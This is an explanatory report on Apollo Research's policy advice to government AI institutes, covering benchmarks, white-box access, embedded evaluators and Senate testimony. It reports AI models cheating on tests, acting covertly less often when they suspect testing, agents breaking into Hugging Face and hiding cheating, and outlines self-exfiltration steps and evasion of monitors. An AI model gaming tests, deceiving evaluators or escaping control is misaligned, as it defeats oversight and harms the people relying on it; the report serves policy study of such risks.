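Some of CAISI's other work overlaps with Apollo's interests. In late 2025, CAISI researchers Hamin and Edelman searched past test records for models that had cheated, and found that some had looked up answers online. In one set of cybersecurity tests, at least 4.8 per cent of the records showed a model succeeding by cheating, for example by crashing the target server instead of exploiting a particular flaw. This cheating resembles the score-gaming in Apollo's memorandum, but Hamin and Edelman used CAISI's own records and were checking whether the scores were valid, not looking for hidden goals.

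CAISI also issued draft guidance on benchmarks in January 2026. The draft has a glossary and a section on reporting results, both of which Apollo had wanted from NIST two years earlier. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* attributes the practices to CAISI's work with leading American AI organisations and to research at NIST and elsewhere, and does not mention Apollo. CAISI did not plan to publish the comments on the draft, so it is hard for outsiders to trace anyone's influence on the final text.

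### Meetings

Apollo Research's *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts*, an undated page that mentions work from December 2025, lists members of CAISI among the people Apollo had met in the preceding months. The list also includes the UK, French and Korean institutes, US intelligence officers, congressional staff and the State Department. Apollo also reports taking part in the first meeting of the international network of AI safety institutes. It does not describe its role at that meeting or what it discussed with CAISI, and it is the only source for these accounts.

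### From safety to security

Apollo's language changed along with the institute's name. In 2024 it wrote to NIST about accidents, public trust and cooperation with Europe, and modelled its incident reporting on medicine. It later proposed an incident regime to counter threats to national security. Its chief executive testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026, and *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) calls scheming "a new kind of insider threat". Much of this change probably came from addressing the government of the day in its own terms, since Apollo still wanted to test for the same deceptive behaviour.

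The meaning of misalignment changed as well as the vocabulary. In 2024, Apollo's example of an aligned system was one that consistently did what its developers had trained or instructed it to do. Pistillo and Stix also counted a model as misaligned if it followed its developer's rules but conflicted with the aims of its government user. Their examples included a model whose rules interfere with intelligence gathering or weapons research. A defence agency would want to know about such a conflict before buying the model, but a model that openly refuses a task is not scheming.

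## What Apollo wants government institutes to do

In 2023 Apollo wanted the British government to inspect AI models itself and eventually to license the companies that build them. In 2026 it proposed that private evaluators working inside those companies do most of the inspecting, while governments set standards and use their buying power. The two plans are compatible, but the newer one would shift work from the institutes to firms like Apollo.

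### A regulator in five steps

In *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), published four weeks before the Bletchley summit, Apollo Research urged governments to explore a common way of classifying AI risks. It also wanted them to decide what those who build, adapt and test AI systems are each responsible for, and to cooperate on enforcement so that careful developers would not lose out to careless ones.

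Apollo also suggested that the summit programme include evaluators demonstrating several dangers and explaining the limits of their tests, and a panel on compute, the processing power used to train a model. Regulators can use compute to identify the models that need the closest scrutiny. But better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, so Apollo feared that relying too heavily on compute would let some dangerous models through. Delegates did see demonstrations, including Apollo's own insider trading test, though the Taskforce may have been planning them anyway.

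A week later, on 11 October, Apollo Research's *Recommendations For The Next Stages Of The Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023) set out five steps by which the Taskforce could become a regulator:

1. coordinate the new field of evaluation, at home and abroad
2. fund outside researchers through grants and contracts
3. give technical advice that the government must by law answer
4. review and inspect the highest-risk models
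5. license AI companies, if the country ever requires licences

The UK institute has gone about halfway toward what Apollo recommends. It publishes Inspect, which other evaluators use, and it has funded outside research, including Apollo's. Apollo had recommended that private organisations be eligible for such funding, so it stood to gain from its own advice.

Apollo modelled the duty to answer advice on the Climate Change Act 2008, which requires ministers to respond to their independent climate advisers. Under Apollo's plan, ministers would have had to explain how they would carry out the Taskforce's recommendations or why they rejected them. The institute is instead part of the government it advises. It examines only models that developers agree to share, and it issues no licences. The government carried out the parts of Apollo's plan that needed money and staff, but not those that needed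 new law.

It also urged the Taskforce to concentrate on national security and on failures that could spread through systems such as energy and communications. Two far-reaching proposals were that the Taskforce run a confidential process with AI companies to screen strategically sensitive information and stop its publication, and that it plan with the intelligence agencies GCHQ and SIS for emergencies such as the illegal spread of a model. The institute's later turn towards security fits this advice, but governments have many reasons of their own to worry about security.

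### Telling governments early

By 2025 Apollo was working on the narrower question of when a developer should tell a government institute what it has found. Developers' safety policies often contain tripwires, which are dangerous capabilities that require the company to add protections or stop once a model has them. But by the time a test detects the full capability, the dangerous model already exists.

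Apollo proposed watching for "precursory capabilities", the smaller abilities that a model needs before it can do something dangerous. Apollo's list of its policy work, *Technical AI Governance*, dates the paper on these capabilities to 6 February 2025. Developers would share these early signs with bodies such as the UK institute and its American counterpart before release.

Suppose the tripwire is a model that can copy itself to an outside server and keep running there. To do this, it must obtain a server, move its weights (the numbers that make up the model), start the copy and avoid a shutdown. In March, the developer's tests show that the model can rent a server but fails at the other steps. The developer tells the UK institute what the model can do, how this was tested and how often the model succeeded. In May, a newer version also moves the weights in three attempts out of ten, and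 the developer sends a second notice. The institute can now build its own test, ask to examine the model before launch and warn other departments while the model still cannot complete all four steps.

In this arrangement, the private company does the testing and the government institute receives the warning. That suits institutes with few powers, but they would depend on developers to look for the right signs and report them honestly. Early signs are also ambiguous. Many useful agents rent servers, so an institute notified of every such agent would learn very little.

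### Why Apollo wants access to models' internal workings

By 2026 Apollo had come to doubt the kind of test it was best known for. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) made evaluations the company's second priority, behind research into how scheming arises, because tests of today's models cannot show what the next generation will do. A week later, Apollo and AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside auditing of AI companies, described a more immediate problem in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). A deceptive model can recognize that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave well until the test is over.

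The best evidence comes from an experiment that Apollo ran with OpenAI on the o3 model. When the researchers removed remarks about being tested from the model's written reasoning, the rate at which o3 acted covertly rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such remarks in a second comparison, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. The suspicion of being tested was therefore changing the model's behaviour. A tester who relied on the 13.2 per cent figure would have underestimated the rate of covert action by almost half.

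Reading a model's reasoning does not reveal every case of test awareness. In Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs of unspoken test awareness at a rate of 6.5 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for awareness that the model put into words. Anthropic could detect the unspoken signs because it could examine the model's internals, which outside testers usually cannot do.

White-box access would let outsiders do the same. Suppose a model scores 95 on the arithmetic exam both with and without the warning memo. It may have been honest, or it may have inferred that the memo was planted as a test. An evaluator who can read the full chain of thought looks there for any mention of this. If there is none, the evaluator searches the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer, for a pattern associated with being tested, then suppresses that pattern, a technique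 known as steering, and repeats the exam. If the score now drops to 45 whenever the memo is present, the model probably behaved well earlier only because it recognised the test.

Apollo also wants evaluators to be able to train models further and to test versions with fewer safeguards, since safety training may hide a bad tendency without removing it. Its most practical request is that outside testers get access equivalent to what a company's own testers relied on, unless the company can show that outside testers do not need it.

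This is a convincing case against relying on inputs and outputs alone, but it is less clear that deeper access would solve the problem. In 2024 Apollo itself judged that no technique for monitoring models' internal workings was robust enough. Suppressing one pattern may also disturb a model in unrelated ways, so a careful tester would have to suppress an irrelevant pattern too and compare the results.

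Companies worry that outsiders with this access could steal a model's weights. In an earlier argument for white-box testing, Apollo Research called the concern serious but pointed out that the cybersecurity industry had solved similar problems. For example, evaluators might analyze a model's internals without being able to copy them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, add that evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees the questions can prepare its model for them. This may be especially hard for an evaluator who works on the developer's computers.

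Apollo suggested that governments' main role be to define adequate access, either in guidelines under the European Union's AI Act or in standard tests for AI that the US government buys for high-stakes uses. It gave neither CAISI nor the UK institute a specific task. It asked for access for external evaluators in general, which could include both institutes as well as private firms.

### Evaluators inside the company

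Even full access may come too late if it begins just before release. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents also found ways to cheat on their tests and spent days trying to hide it.

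Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026) says that no test of a finished model could have caught this problem, because it arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do serious damage through internal deployment, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk depends on the company rather than the model, such as whether its monitors cover every system and how staff respond to an alarm. An outsider who receives only the finished model cannot check any of that.

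In its summit proposals, Apollo had already called for safety checks throughout a system's life. The UK institute also recommends testing at intervals, for instance when a model in training surpasses the previous best or when a developer gives a released model new tools. By September 2026, the companies' leaders had called for pacing AI development and made a new promise to give outside evaluators access like an employee's.

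Apollo published a design for this work the next day. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the developer makes claims about safety, and evaluators inside the company try to verify or disprove them and report publicly. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) followed on 1 October with four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence. They concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that align or control it or its successors:

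- training did not reward subversion
- strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it
- the model never attempted it while in use inside the company
- the company would detect the reasoning behind it

To check the claim about training, an embedded evaluator might search the training records for tasks on which the model scored higher after switching off a monitor. One confirmed case would disprove the claim. If the evaluator found none, that would support the claim only for the records searched, and a large training run produces more records than a small team can read.

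Apollo Research concedes that outside evaluators cannot know a developer's training runs as well as the developer does. It still argues for using outside evaluators because they can examine secret material and publish only their conclusion, which makes a developer's claim more credible without revealing the secrets. They can also build up expertise on scheming and use it at several companies, but only if such assessments become normal across the industry. This reasoning applies to any outside evaluator, including a government institute, which could spread its expertise in the same way.

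The idea got its first trial within weeks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), dated 16 November, announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months on questions that closely match the four claims. Apollo will publish two reports. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

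A tighter rule applies to what Apollo learns by talking to OpenAI's staff. Apollo can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. This is a useful protection because readers will know where information is missing, though not what it is.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators, which also include METR, Transluce and Goodfire, but argues that the pilot falls short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI decides what each assessment needs and provides it, such as selected models, training data and monitoring records. This is far more than Apollo would get from a test just before release. OpenAI says the programme meets its commitments under a White House accord, but the published terms make it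 an agreement between companies, with no role for CAISI.

### What Hobbhahn told the Senate

Apollo's chief executive, Hobbhahn, took the same concerns to a Senate homeland security subcommittee on 30 September 2026. He proposed four steps, and Liu highlights three recommendations in a report on the hearing: independent evaluations throughout a model's development; stronger monitoring during training, testing and deployment; and efforts to preserve people's ability to inspect models' reasoning. Outsiders would do the evaluations, but developers would have to do much of the rest because they run the training and decide how models reason. Liu mentions no role for CAISI.

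Hobbhahn argued that AI capabilities were improving faster than the means of controlling them. When asked to speed up the code for training a small model, Anthropic's Claude made it three times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. Claude was also leading 26 per cent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. These figures show how much a misaligned model could affect if it were doing the research, but they are not evidence that Claude is misaligned.

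When a senator asked how far away models were from communicating in a form that people could not clearly interpret, Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English, and partly in a way they could not follow. He said that there was no reliable technical solution, and that training other models to translate would be "very brittle". That makes the recommendation to preserve readable reasoning more urgent, but harder to turn into a rule that a government could enforce.

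### Apollo's interest, and the case for public testing

Apollo would benefit if developers and governments took this advice. It earns money from developers, sells the monitoring tool Watcher and has become an embedded evaluator itself. When Apollo Research (2026) announced its change to a public benefit corporation on 20 January, it predicted that AI safety would become a large market and said it intended to "build out and shape this market". It argued that it would struggle to meet the demand as a non-profit and that the risks required safety work on a much larger scale.

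Apollo Research responded to worries about bias by publishing norms on security, science communication and conflicts of interest. It posted them on 26 November 2025 to explain how it maintains scientific integrity and handles sensitive information. It also added corporate governance mechanisms when it changed its legal form, and put its products under a separate team. A company's own norms depend on its willingness to apply them when a large customer objects. Apollo's right to publish the limits of its work at OpenAI is a better safeguard, because readers can check whether Apollo uses it.

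Apollo's advice could be right despite its commercial interest. Apollo was asking for a public regulator in 2023, when it was small and funded mostly by philanthropy, and some of the evidence on evaluation awareness comes from the developers. The interest matters more in deciding who should do the testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. It proposes an independent clearinghouse to handle accreditation and funding, which would stop developers from punishing a critical evaluator by hiring a more lenient one.

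The best case for testing done mainly by governments also starts from independence. AISI argues that outside evaluations are more legitimate because the evaluators have no conflicts of interest, including when they choose which risks to test. It says this of both governments and other third parties, but a public institute that does not depend on developers' fees has the stronger claim to independence. Apollo's 2023 proposal added that tests involving national security or biological weapons need the state's backing and can draw on its intelligence. A public inspector could also have legal authority to act on a bad result, as Apollo once wanted, whereas a private evaluator can only report it.

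The usual objection is that governments lack the capacity. In 2023 Apollo Research wrote that governments often lacked the technical expertise to design good standards and relied heavily on outsiders. The UK institute's 100-odd specialists have weakened that objection in Britain. But six people working for four months is two years of one person's work, and that covers only one developer and one type of risk. A government that wanted to embed teams in every leading company, for every serious danger, would need many more specialists or have to hire firms like Apollo.

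Government testing can also lack independence and openness. Officials at the renamed CAISI were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story republished by PBS News, and the White House kept its testing framework secret. A government may have political or military reasons to want a particular result, and it can classify a finding that a private evaluator would have published. In private testing, the developer can withhold evidence as confidential. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most and protect AI companies more than the public.

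Some American bills would combine the two approaches by having the government license private evaluators. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026), a LessWrong post from November, lists draft conditions heard from people involved in writing them. Evaluators might have to be for-profit, wait before hiring former staff of AI companies and refuse money from funders connected with those companies. This account is second-hand, and the drafts may change. The for-profit condition would exclude METR but not Apollo, while the limits on hiring and funding could exclude either.
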